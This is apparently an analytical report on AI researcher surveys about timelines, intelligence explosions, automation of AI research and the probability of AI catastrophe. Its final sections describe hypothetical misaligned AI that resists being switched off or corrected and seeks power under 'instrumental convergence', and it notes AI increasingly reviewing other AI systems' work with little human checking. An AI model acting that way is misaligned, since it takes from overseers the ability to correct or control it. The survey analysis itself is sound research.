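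The preprint also suggests, based on the team's testing of the questions, that some people misread them. They might think of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks, or take FAOL to mean that employers have actually replaced everyone, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility.

Physical work alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because respondents expected AI to master at least one physical task long before FAOL. In 2023 they gave AI an even chance of being able to install the electrical wiring in a new home within 17 years, compared with 22 years for proving publishable mathematical theorems, 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. Some physical jobs are harder to automate than wiring, but if respondents thought robots were hopeless in general, they would have given a much later date for wiring too.

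Grace and colleagues made a third estimate without asking for a date. They asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it, and projected that pace forward. If an area had covered a fifth of the distance in five years, for example, it would need another 20. The median projection was 19 years, close to the HLMI answer and far from the FAOL one. This method ignores acceleration, which would bring the date closer, and 60 per cent of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in their area. But the projections are for separate areas of AI, and the slowest of these would delay a machine that has to be good at everything.

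These comparisons give some reason to prefer the HLMI date, 2042, but not to ignore the other date, 2098. The 56-year gap between the two answers in 2024 is about three times the 19 years by which the HLMI forecast has moved since 2016.

### How individual answers become one date

Each respondent gives three pairs of a probability and a time. Half estimate how many years it will be until the chance of HLMI reaches 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The other half estimate the chance of HLMI within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts calls these the fixed-probabilities and fixed-years versions.

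The analysts then fit a curve to each person's three points, showing the probability that the person gives to HLMI by any year. AI Impacts uses the gamma distribution, whose curves start at zero and climb towards 100 per cent. One number sets the curve's shape and another stretches it over time. The analysts average everyone's curves year by year, and the published date is the year in which this average reaches 50 per cent.

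Suppose that three researchers, Ana, Ben and Chloe, answer the fixed-probabilities version:

| | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.5 years | 10 years | 33 years |
| Ben | 3 years | 20 years | 66 years |
| Chloe | 15 years | 100 years | 332 years |

These answers fit a simple kind of gamma curve, in which the chance that HLMI has still not arrived halves every 10 years for Ana, every 20 for Ben and every 100 for Chloe. After 20 years, Ana's probability of HLMI is 75 per cent, Ben's is 50 and Chloe's is 13, for an average of 46 per cent. After 23 years, they are about 80, 55 and 15 per cent, and the average is almost exactly 50. AI Impacts' method would therefore put HLMI 23 years away. The median of their three 50 per cent answers is 20 years, and the mean is 43.

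Suppose Chloe is ten times as pessimistic and puts HLMI 1,000 years away, with the rest of her curve stretched to match. The median stays at 20 years, while the mean rises to 343. The date from the averaged curve moves only from 23 years to 28, because Chloe's probability can't fall below zero. This resistance to extreme answers is a good reason to average curves instead of dates.

The early part of an averaged curve, however, mostly reflects the most optimistic people, and the late part mostly reflects the most pessimistic. With Chloe's original answers, the average reaches 10 per cent after about three years, when Ana's probability is 19 per cent and Chloe's is 2. It doesn't reach 90 per cent until year 175, when nearly all the remaining doubt is Chloe's. So the 2023 forecast of a 10 per cent chance of HLMI by 2027 doesn't mean that a typical researcher gave it 10 per cent. The average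 would be the same if a tenth of the respondents were certain of it and everyone else ruled it out.

Every gamma curve eventually approaches 100 per cent, so none can properly represent someone who thinks HLMI may never be possible. This might matter little if few researchers hold that view. Only 3.9 per cent of respondents in the Cybernews survey thought AGI could not be built, as Playtech reports, though HLMI is a more demanding standard.

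The 2016 survey shows how much the method can affect the result. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median answer of 100 years for a 50 per cent chance of FAOL, or 2116, while the averaged curves give 2136. The question format may explain part of the 20-year difference, since the median presumably covers only people who named a number of years, while the curves include everyone.

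The question's format has a large effect. In 2023, the fixed-probabilities answers implied a 50 per cent chance of HLMI within 17 years, and the fixed-years answers implied the same chance within 34 years. AI Impacts gives the two versions equal weight because it doesn't know which is more accurate. One plausible reason for the difference is that asking about the next 10, 20 and 50 years suggests that these are sensible periods to consider, and a cautious person can give a low probability for each. AI Impacts then has to extrapolate from a fitted curve to find when that person's probability would reach 50 per cent.

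A seemingly minor change in question format moved the 2023 date by 17 years, more than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between 2022 and 2023. The trend toward earlier dates is still fairly reliable, because AI Impacts used both formats in each of those surveys and the effect should largely cancel out. Even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was sooner than the 37 years of the combined 2022 forecast. The shift to a date earlier than 2060 is therefore much more reliable than the specific year 2047.

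Smaller choices in the analysis change the date less. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 date as 2059, then revised it to 2060 after improving its data cleaning and making minor changes to its code. Tom Adamczewski examined the larger choices in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, which AI Impacts published in 2024. AI Impacts also released the code for a reanalysis of the 2023 round, so other researchers can combine the same answers in different ways.

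No method of averaging can make up for disagreement among the respondents. The combined forecast became statistically more precise in 2023 because the sample was nearly four times as large, but individual answers did not converge. Respondents may not have realised how far apart they were. When AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive, 44 per cent said "not much" and only 10 per cent said "a lot".

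### What a date shows about current methods

The HLMI forecast supports the timing part of the incremental-engineering claim. Because HLMI is harder than AGI, someone who expects HLMI by 2042 should also expect AGI by then. The FAOL forecast is not strong evidence against that timing, because AGI could arrive decades before machines can do the last few jobs.

The dates are much weaker evidence about whether current methods are enough. A researcher could be certain that HLMI needs another fundamental idea and still arrive at the published date of 2042. In December 2024, she might have given the idea a 5 per cent chance of turning up each year and expected HLMI four years after it did. The chance that the idea had turned up would pass 50 per cent in the fourteenth year, which would put HLMI at about 2042.

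A late date doesn't imply doubts about current methods either. A second researcher might think today's methods would produce HLMI with a thousand times as much compute. Developers would reach that amount in just over five years if compute keeps growing 3.75-fold a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues report, or in 17 years if investment stops growing and only the hardware improves. Her date depends on what she thinks investors will do, while her opinion of the methods is the same in both cases.

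Still, the 13-year shift in 2023 is some evidence about how researchers view current methods. They moved their HLMI forecasts earlier just after seeing existing techniques produce much more capable systems, and the simplest explanation is that they expected fewer obstacles. But they could equally have seen money and talent flowing into the field and concluded that someone would find the missing ideas sooner.

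AI Impacts told respondents to assume that science continues undisrupted. This rules out a war or a ban, so the HLMI date is a forecast of what would happen if nothing went badly wrong. It also lets respondents count on decades of further discoveries, which makes it harder to separate the progress they expect from engineering from the progress they expect from new ideas. To test the incremental-engineering claim, AI Impacts would have to ask for a second date on the assumption that nobody has another fundamental idea. If the two dates were close together, researchers would be expecting most of the progress to come from engineering.

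In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked respondents to estimate how much less AI would have progressed over the previous decade if it had received only half as much of some input. According to the preprint, they thought the most progress would have been lost if the cost of computing had fallen half as much, and the least if researchers had put in half the effort or algorithms had improved half as much. This fits the view that AI has advanced mainly because developers could afford bigger systems.

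However, the evidence is weak. Respondents thought that every input had contributed substantially, and Grace and colleagues read the fairly even results as counting against the idea that cheap computing is the dominant cause of progress. Suspiciously many people answered that halving an input would not have reduced progress at all, or that it would have eliminated it, which suggests that some misunderstood the question. "Progress in algorithms" also covers both small improvements and fundamental ideas, so even answers from people who understood the question would not show which of these they thought AI could have done without.

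## Do researchers expect AI to improve itself at a runaway pace?

Most AI researchers who have answered survey questions about an intelligence explosion treat it as a real possibility, but only a minority think it likely. In the AI Impacts survey of October 2023, 29 per cent thought a standard argument for an intelligence explosion was probably right, 24 per cent gave it about an even chance, and 47 per cent thought it was probably wrong. Opinion had hardly changed since 2016, although the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence was 14 years earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2016 one.

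### The argument that AI Impacts presented

AI Impacts has three questions on the subject, and each respondent in 2023 received at most one of them. One question presents the argument that "if AI systems do nearly all research and development", improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, "including further progress in AI". According to the argument, this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. Respondents choose one of five answers to the question "How likely do you find this argument to be broadly correct?"

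The 2016 and 2022 figures below come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The 2023 figures come from *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a LessWrong post that reproduces the published results.

| Is the argument broadly correct? | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% | 23% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 22% | 21% | 24% |
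| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |

If we count the five bands as 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent, respondents in the 2016 survey gave the argument, on average, a 43 per cent chance of being right. The average was 45 per cent in 2022 and 44 per cent in 2023. The 2023 column is based on 299 answers, so each of its figures has a margin of error of up to five percentage points, and the small shifts between rounds are weak evidence of a change in opinion.

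How many researchers accept the argument depends on how one counts those who answered "about even chance". In its summary of the 2022 round, AI Impacts grouped them with those who found the argument likely and reported 54 per cent. If it had grouped them with the doubters instead, the doubters would have made up 67 per cent. "About even chance" covers probabilities from 41 to 60 per cent, so the share who thought in 2023 that the argument was more likely right than wrong could be anywhere from 29 to 53 per cent.

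Agreeing with the argument commits a researcher to little. As with Müller and Bostrom's questions, a respondent need not believe the premise, which here is that AI does nearly all research and development, and the conclusion is only that the feedback loop "could" speed things up. But the question is also too demanding in one respect, because it concerns technology in general, including drugs that need clinical trials and power stations that take years to build. A researcher who expects AI to redesign itself within months, while medicine and construction lag far behind, should answer "unlikely" even though she expects the kind of runaway that the incremental-engineering claim describes.

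### Two years or thirty years after HLMI

For its other two questions, AI Impacts told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point. One group estimated the chance that the rate of global technological improvement would "dramatically increase (e.g. by a factor of ten)" as a result of machine intelligence. The other estimated the chance that there would be machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions". Each person gave one estimate for the first two years after HLMI and another for the first thirty.

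In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom similarly asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty years of high-level machine intelligence.

| Median estimate | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatically faster technological progress (AI Impacts, 2016, 2022 and 2023) | 20% | 80% |
| Machines vastly better at all professions (AI Impacts, 2016) | 10% | 50% |
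| Machines vastly better at all professions (AI Impacts, 2022 and 2023) | 10% | 60% |
| Machines far better than every human in most professions (Müller and Bostrom) | 10% | 75% |

The two-year estimates are the most informative about a runaway. For technology to advance ten times as fast after two years, its pace must more than triple each year. Over thirty years, the same increase takes growth of only 8 per cent a year, and Bostrom classes a transition that lasts decades as slow. Cheap machine workers in ordinary laboratories might bring about that slower increase without redesigning themselves. A researcher could therefore give the median thirty-year answer of 80 per cent and still be sure that there will be no intelligence explosion.

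In its question about vastly better machines, AI Impacts explained "vastly better" as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper", so a machine no more capable than the first HLMI counts if it costs far less to run. Genewein and colleagues report that a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute each year, which comes to a factor of about 190,000 over thirty years. If that trend continued, the answer for thirty years should be close to 100 per cent. The median answer was 60 per cent, so respondents either expected the trend to stop or, more plausibly, overlooked the words about cost and judged the question as one about ability.

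Grace and colleagues conclude from the three questions that the median respondent did not expect an intelligence explosion but gave the possibility substantial weight. That seems right for the two-year estimates. A median of 10 or 20 per cent means that respondents thought it unlikely, but most people would take even a 10 per cent chance of such a large change seriously.

Müller and Bostrom's higher figure for thirty years may reflect whom they surveyed. About two-thirds of their 170 respondents had attended conferences on AGI or on the philosophy and theory of AI, where interest in superintelligence is more common than in the field as a whole. Among the 29 respondents from their list of the hundred most-cited authors, the median estimates were 5 per cent for two years and 50 per cent for thirty.

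Their question also covered a different stretch of progress, from machines that do most jobs as well as a typical person to machines that far outdo the best person. The AI Impacts question started from machines that already beat human workers at everything. Even so, the two-year median was 10 per cent in both cases. Perhaps respondents see the two stretches as equally hard to cross, but they may also have given a stock low answer because two years seemed too short for such an enormous change.

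### How researchers picture the process

Survey percentages don't show what respondents imagine when they call a runaway likely or unlikely. To find out, Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven had written papers on AI-assisted research or on intelligence explosions, and eight came from workshops at two leading conferences, including one on models that improve themselves without human supervision. The other ten came through referrals and professional contacts, some of them made at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study. The interviewers asked for names of people who might disagree, but most participants had probably thought about the subject far more than others in the field.

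Of the 25 participants, 20 ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Field and colleagues also recorded technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 of the interviews, so at least 11 people expressed such doubts and still ranked the risk that highly. Many of them reasoned that faster AI research makes every other danger arrive sooner, and one said that it "just speeds up other threat models". Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

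There was more agreement about how the process would start. Seventeen participants described roughly the same path, which has three stages:

1. AI tools speed up researchers' programming, while people still supervise the work closely.
2. AI handles whole parts of a research project by itself, and people set the direction.
3. AI runs complete cycles of research, from the idea to the experiment to the next idea.

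A professor in China predicted that people will be the bottleneck at the third stage and that companies will try to remove them "by all means". A company researcher had worked out a rough schedule using figures from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of the tasks AI agents can complete, in human working time. He thought this length was doubling about every four months and that systems needed perhaps five more doublings to manage a 40-hour task, which would take until about spring 2027.

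The participants disagreed most about whether anything would block runaway self-improvement. Compute came up as a limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen people distinguished carrying out research from coming up with ideas for it, and most of them expected AI to find the ideas harder. Two of them thought the hard part was judging ideas, since a language model can already produce any number of them. A PhD student said judgement might be difficult to learn because most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, whereas models tend to learn what is typical of their training data. Another participant suggested that self-improvement takes off only once a model can reliably evaluate its own answers.

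A single bottleneck of this kind can hold back the whole process. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, apply a rule from computing called Amdahl's law. If AI does a share p of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job goes 1/(1 − p) times as fast. Research goes twice as fast if AI does half the work, and ten times as fast if it does 90 per cent. So if judging ideas takes a fifth of researchers' time and AI can't help with it, research can go at most five times as fast, however well AI writes code.

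The same formula shows why companies may not stop automating partway. Automating the first half of the work doubles the pace, but so does going from 90 to 95 per cent, which raises it from ten times the original speed to twenty. Automating a task therefore adds the most speed when few human tasks remain.

Field and colleagues found that researchers at the leading AI companies mostly thought they could automate AI research through incremental improvements. Academics more often saw fundamental obstacles that would take conceptual breakthroughs to overcome. This disagreement is close to the one over the incremental-engineering claim, but it concerns only the automation of AI research, not any runaway self-improvement that might follow.

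The groups were small, with seven people who currently worked at such companies and nine academics, five of them PhD students. Field and colleagues also had an AI system, Claude, sort the transcripts into categories for this comparison, and no researcher independently repeated the sorting. Some participants didn't fit the division between the groups. One professor saw no obstacle to AI doing a PhD student's work, because he pictured that work as a huge search through possible settings for training a model. One company researcher thought self-improvement was already happening gradually and objected to treating it as something that will suddenly start one day.

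The PhD student who worried about judgement doubted that current language models could have paradigm-shifting ideas, but expected AI to find much more efficient ways of training models within a year or two. On this view, AI can speed up its own development considerably while depending on people for the rare idea that changes the field.

### How many people hold both beliefs

In its October 2026 survey of 103 researchers, Cybernews asked about recursive self-improvement. It defined this as a system helping to create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human intervention. According to Playtech, 26.2 per cent said AI can already do this, and another 21.4 per cent expected it within two years. Another 35 per cent thought it would take between three and 25 years, and 2.9 per cent said it would never happen.

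Few of the 27 people (26.2 per cent) who think that AI is already improving itself can have meant a runaway. Only about six respondents said that superintelligence already exists, so at least 21 people believe that AI is improving itself but is not yet superintelligent. They were probably thinking of systems that write code for their successors, which is the start of the path that Field and colleagues' participants described.

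Cybernews also asked how plausible it is that a system capable of self-improvement will pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Of the respondents, 30.4 per cent found this very plausible, 33.3 per cent somewhat plausible and 7.8 per cent not at all plausible.

On the question about current methods, 45.6 per cent of respondents thought they were enough, or might be enough, to reach AGI. That belief and the one in this answer together resemble the incremental-engineering claim, but the totals only set limits on how many people hold both, as with the claim's four parts.

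The lowest possible figure comes from supposing that the groups overlap as little as they can. Since 63.7 per cent found the risk plausible, 36.3 per cent did not. Even if all of those were among the 45.6 per cent with some confidence in current methods, 9.3 per cent would be left who hold both beliefs. The highest possible figure comes from supposing that everyone in the smaller group also belongs to the larger one, which gives 45.6 per cent. In general, if A per cent hold one belief and B per cent hold the other, then

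max(0, A + B − 100) ≤ percentage who hold both ≤ min(A, B).

Here "max" means the larger of the two numbers in brackets and "min" the smaller. The true share is therefore between 9.3 and 45.6 per cent, or roughly nine to 47 people. It would be about 29 per cent if the two answers were statistically unrelated, but there is no good reason to assume this, because people who are impressed by current systems may be more inclined both to trust the methods and to fear the results.

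If only firm answers are counted, the shares are 19.4 per cent for those who said that current methods are enough and 30.4 per cent for those who found the risk very plausible. These add up to less than 100 per cent, so it is possible that nobody gave both answers, and at most 19.4 per cent did.

The lower limit is also zero when a third belief is included. For three beliefs, the limit is the sum of the percentages minus 200, or zero if the result is negative. Adding the 47.6 per cent who think that self-improvement exists or will arrive within two years to the two broader groups gives a sum of 156.9, which is below 200.

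Even an exact count of the people who hold these beliefs would include some who reject the incremental-engineering claim. A person can believe that current methods "might" be enough without believing that they are, and can see a self-improving system as a major risk because criminals could use it, without expecting runaway improvement.

### The dispute over feedback in 2026

In September 2026, more than 20 researchers published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Pistillo and colleagues credit the paper to Cambridge and GovAI, an AI policy think tank. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped found modern AI, as well as OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Pachocki and Clark signed in a personal capacity, according to the Greek news article *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή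 «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (InfoCom, 2026).

According to Moskovsky Komsomolets' *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»* (2026), the paper defines an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Early evidence suggests that an explosion driven by software is possible, according to the paper. A developer can run many copies of an AI system at the same time, so fully automating AI research could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand people who now develop the most advanced models. Research projects that take people months could be fully automated within a few years, according to Srugim's *'מיליוני חוקרים דיגיטליים'*, an Israeli account of the paper.

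The authors do not predict an explosion. InfoCom notes that they list three things that might slow or prevent one: hardware limits, the difficulty of fully automating research, and diminishing returns. Their signatures are evidence that prominent researchers, including some at the companies, take the possibility seriously enough to want governments to prepare. The signatures don't show how likely each author thinks an explosion is, and the more than 20 signers are not a representative sample of the field because they chose to sign a warning.

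Both sides agree that AI now helps with AI research. They disagree about the size of what Yudkowsky called k, which here is the number of further doublings in AI's research ability that each doubling leads to. If k is 0.5, one doubling leads to half of another, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of two doublings, which makes AI four times as able. If k is 0.8, the total is five doublings, or a factor of 32. Growth is unlimited only if k is 1 or more.

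So a strong feedback loop can produce very large gains without becoming a runaway. Each of the three obstacles in the September paper would lower k. For example, millions of AI researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments.

Two attempts to measure the feedback came out in November 2026, with different results. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its models were improving on well-specified tests very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers then applied a similar measure to their own company, with richer data, and found only a small increase.

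METR's figure is hard to check because Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report, saying it would help competitors. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

OpenAI's progress sped up only slightly even though, according to Pistillo and colleagues, its research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human labour by November. If an AI workday were worth as much as a human one, that would be like having nearly seven times the human workforce. So either the agents' work is worth much less per day, or something other than labour, such as compute, limits the pace of progress.

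Anthropic's figures suggest a similar gap between activity and progress. By November, Claude was writing more than 90 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase. If AI had been doing 90 per cent of all the research work instantly, Amdahl's law would imply a tenfold speed-up. Even METR's estimate is only twofold, which suggests that either writing code was never most of the work or people and machines now spend much of their time waiting for something else.

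Estimates of how much more each researcher gets done are higher than the OpenAI result but measure something different. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He calculated, using several standard economic models, that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and he notes that others at METR disagree with him.

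Even if he is right, research may not go twice as fast. If the pace of progress depends equally on researchers' output and on compute, growing with the square root of each, doubling researchers' output without more compute would raise the pace by only 41 per cent.

Asking staff how much AI helps them does not reliably solve these problems. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey of how employees used the company's models, and judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. Its reasons included the small sample, the wording, and its own earlier research showing that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

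Faster progress can also have causes other than feedback. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, compared several possible trend lines with past scores on four measures of AI capability. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, a change in method.

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers several explanations for an unusually large jump by Anthropic. The company may have been catching up with its rivals, or it may have used a large increase in compute that it can't repeat. The new model costs about five times as much as its predecessor, which is some evidence for the compute explanation. Another possibility is that AI had made Anthropic's researchers so productive that a feedback loop had begun, but Todd doubts this.

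The sceptics whom Mother Jones describes argue that capabilities grew throughout this period while companies poured in money and compute, and that this growth in spending may not continue. They also point out that most measurements come from simulated tests, and that the effects of AI are harder to see in data on real-world use. These points count against the idea that AI has begun to drive its own improvement, though they don't rule out AI that surpasses people in many fields.

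Field and colleagues defined an intelligence explosion as a process that must also reach a point where it no longer needs people. Pistillo and colleagues divide this transfer of control into execution, review and decisions. AI has taken over most of the execution, such as writing code. It is also taking over the review of other AI systems' work, since people look at only a tiny fraction of what the agents do. It has taken over decisions the least, since people still set the broad direction of research and approve the most consequential steps, such as releasing a model.

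That may change quickly. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Pistillo and colleagues report that the leading companies expect AI to develop its successors without human involvement in 2027 or 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, said that autumn that the intelligence explosion seemed to be "happening in 2027 after all". However, Mother Jones found that even in the small community that worries about an AI takeover, most people thought the extreme risks were more likely a few years away.

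A single estimate of the current speed-up, even an accurate one, can't show whether k is above or below 1. A company whose research goes twice as fast might stay at that speed or reach four times the old speed a few months later. To tell which is happening, researchers would need to repeat the same tests over time and record how much compute the company used each time.

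## How likely do researchers think catastrophe is, and do they accept the argument for it?

In December 2024, the median AI researcher in the AI Impacts survey put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or something comparably bad, at 10 per cent. A year earlier, a slight majority of respondents had agreed that a well-known argument for the danger points to an important problem. But very few researchers name extinction as their main worry about AI. A researcher can also give catastrophe a sizeable probability without accepting any particular account of how it would happen.

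### The estimates

AI Impacts asks about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A future in which people survive but permanently lose control over their own affairs would therefore count. Each respondent randomly gets one of three versions of the question. In the general version, they estimate the chance that future AI advances will ever cause such an outcome. The century version adds that it must happen within a hundred years. In the loss-of-control version, the cause has to be "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", which leaves out, for example, a war that people fight with AI weapons that work as intended. Grace and colleagues report the 2023 results:

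| Version | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Century | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Loss of control | 661 | 10% | 51% |

The century and loss-of-control versions each describe something narrower than the general version, so neither should get higher estimates. The century version got lower ones, which suggests that some respondents think a catastrophe could take longer than a hundred years. The loss-of-control version got slightly higher ones, which makes no sense if one takes the answers literally. With samples of this size, the four-point gap could be chance, or naming a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

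For 2024, Portfolio reports a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18.3 per cent on the general version. Across all three versions, the mean among the 1,489 respondents was 18.2 per cent. Of these, 51 per cent put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent at 25 per cent or more.

The median on the general version doubled in 14 months, but opinion may not have changed much. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5 and 10, so the median jumps from 5 to 10 per cent once half of them give at least 10. In 2023, 47 per cent already did, or about 46.5 per cent when that year's three versions are pooled. In 2024 the share was 51 per cent, a rise of four or five percentage points.

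The published figures imply that the 26 per cent of respondents who thought catastrophe most likely gave it an average probability of between 27 and 60 per cent. They also imply that at most 26 per cent of respondents, and possibly none, thought catastrophe more likely than not.

AI Impacts also asks all respondents a broader question, in which they assume that HLMI will exist and divide 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023, the median for "extremely bad" was 5 per cent and the mean was 9 per cent. Zhang and colleagues found a median of 2 per cent for the same outcome in a 2019 survey, which Grace and colleagues cite.

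Sixty-eight per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But 48 per cent of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance, and 59 per cent of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least that much.

Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability that respondents gave to an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14 to 9 per cent, and the share who gave it at least 10 per cent fell from 48 to 38 per cent. Both figures fell even though the forecast date for HLMI became 13 years earlier over the same period.

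### What a probability leaves out

People who give the same probability of catastrophe may expect different things to go wrong. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes three causes of risk. In misuse, people deliberately use AI to do harm. In misalignment, an AI system pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. Systemic risks, such as mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of power, arise from the way AI changes society as a whole.

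Two researchers might both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent and yet reject each other's reasons. One might fear terrorists with engineered viruses but be sure that AI systems will always obey their users, while the other fears disobedient AI systems but is sure that governments will stop the terrorists.

People who accept the same argument can also give very different numbers. Suppose that catastrophe requires developers to build a system with dangerous goals, then fail to notice, and then fail to stop it. Someone who gives each step an 80 per cent chance, once the earlier ones have happened, arrives at 51 per cent. Someone who gives each step 30 per cent arrives at less than 3 per cent. SMARTmania's Czech news article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares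 the odds of extinction to a coin toss. That comparison doesn't show which steps he thinks are likely.

In their 2022 survey of language researchers, Michael and colleagues asked whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Grace and colleagues note that 36 per cent agreed and 64 per cent disagreed. These answers are hard to interpret because a researcher who puts the chance at 5 per cent could reasonably give either one.

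Researchers may also take the danger seriously but think poorly of the public discussion. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research, and 55 per cent answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent".

### Russell's argument about goals

AI Impacts comes closer to testing an argument when it presents Stuart Russell's case for the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. Its summary includes the warning that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

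Suppose, for example, that a water authority has an AI system divide 100 units of water between farms and a river, and scores it only on the size of the harvest. If every extra unit helps the crops, the system will give the farms all 100 units, even though the authority also wanted the fish to live, because the score doesn't include them. If the authority adds a rule that the river must get at least 10 units, the river will get exactly 10. The system can sacrifice anything valuable that the score leaves out for a slightly better result, and a more capable system will find more ways to do this.

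AI Impacts followed the summary with three questions, which respondents answered in 2023 as follows, according to Grace and colleagues:

- Does the argument point at an important problem? It is "very important" according to 41 per cent and "among the most important problems in the field" according to another 13 per cent.
- How hard is the problem compared with others in AI? "Harder", said 36 per cent, and "much harder", said 21 per cent.
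- How valuable is it to work on the problem today? Respondents did not generally think it more valuable than work on other problems in AI.

They rated the problem as more important, more urgent and harder than respondents had in 2016.

Someone may think a problem important and hard but not urgent because they expect dangerous systems to be decades away or doubt that anyone can usefully study them before they exist. Both views were easier to hold in 2023, when the combined forecast put HLMI 24 years away.

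The 54 per cent who called the problem at least very important may not accept an argument for catastrophe. In the water authority example, people would notice the dry river and switch the system off. The mistake would become a catastrophe only if the system also prevented people from correcting it. Many safety researchers think an advanced system would try to do so, because almost any goal is easier to reach if the system stays switched on and has more resources. Systems with very different goals may therefore all seek to protect themselves and gain power, a tendency these researchers call "instrumental convergence".

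Respondents were less convinced that AI would seek power. In 2023, AI Impacts asked how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems of 2043 would have each of 11 traits. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median answer below "even chance". Grace and colleagues point out that power-seeking is central to a prominent argument for extinction-level danger. However, respondents who thought this trait unlikely by 2043 could still think it likely later, and there was no consensus even on this trait.

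People might catch a misaligned system early if they could see why it makes its decisions. AI Impacts asked how likely it was that users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, and 61 per cent of respondents put the chance below 40 per cent. So respondents tended to accept that people will struggle to understand AI systems, but to doubt that the systems will seek power.

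### Whether doubters know the argument

Some researchers may doubt the argument because they have never encountered it. To test this, Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading conference, and about a tenth replied. Roughly two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were safety researchers.

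Field asked respondents how well they knew four ideas from AI safety. These were alignment, instrumental convergence, scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people) and coherent extrapolated volition (the proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed).

| Idea | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know a fair amount, or know it well |
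|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

Twenty-one per cent of respondents claimed to know at least a fair amount about instrumental convergence, though the paper's abstract wrongly describes this as the share who had heard of it. Respondents also had gaps in their knowledge of machine learning itself, as 41 per cent had at most heard of Markov random fields, a standard tool for modelling how variables depend on one another. Not knowing a specialist term is therefore weak evidence that someone hasn't considered the idea. Although most respondents didn't know the term "instrumental convergence" well, 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

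People who knew more about safety ideas tended to worry more. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and squaring this one shows that the two measures share about 5 per cent of their variation. Field concludes that familiarity and concern are strongly linked, but this correlation is weak.

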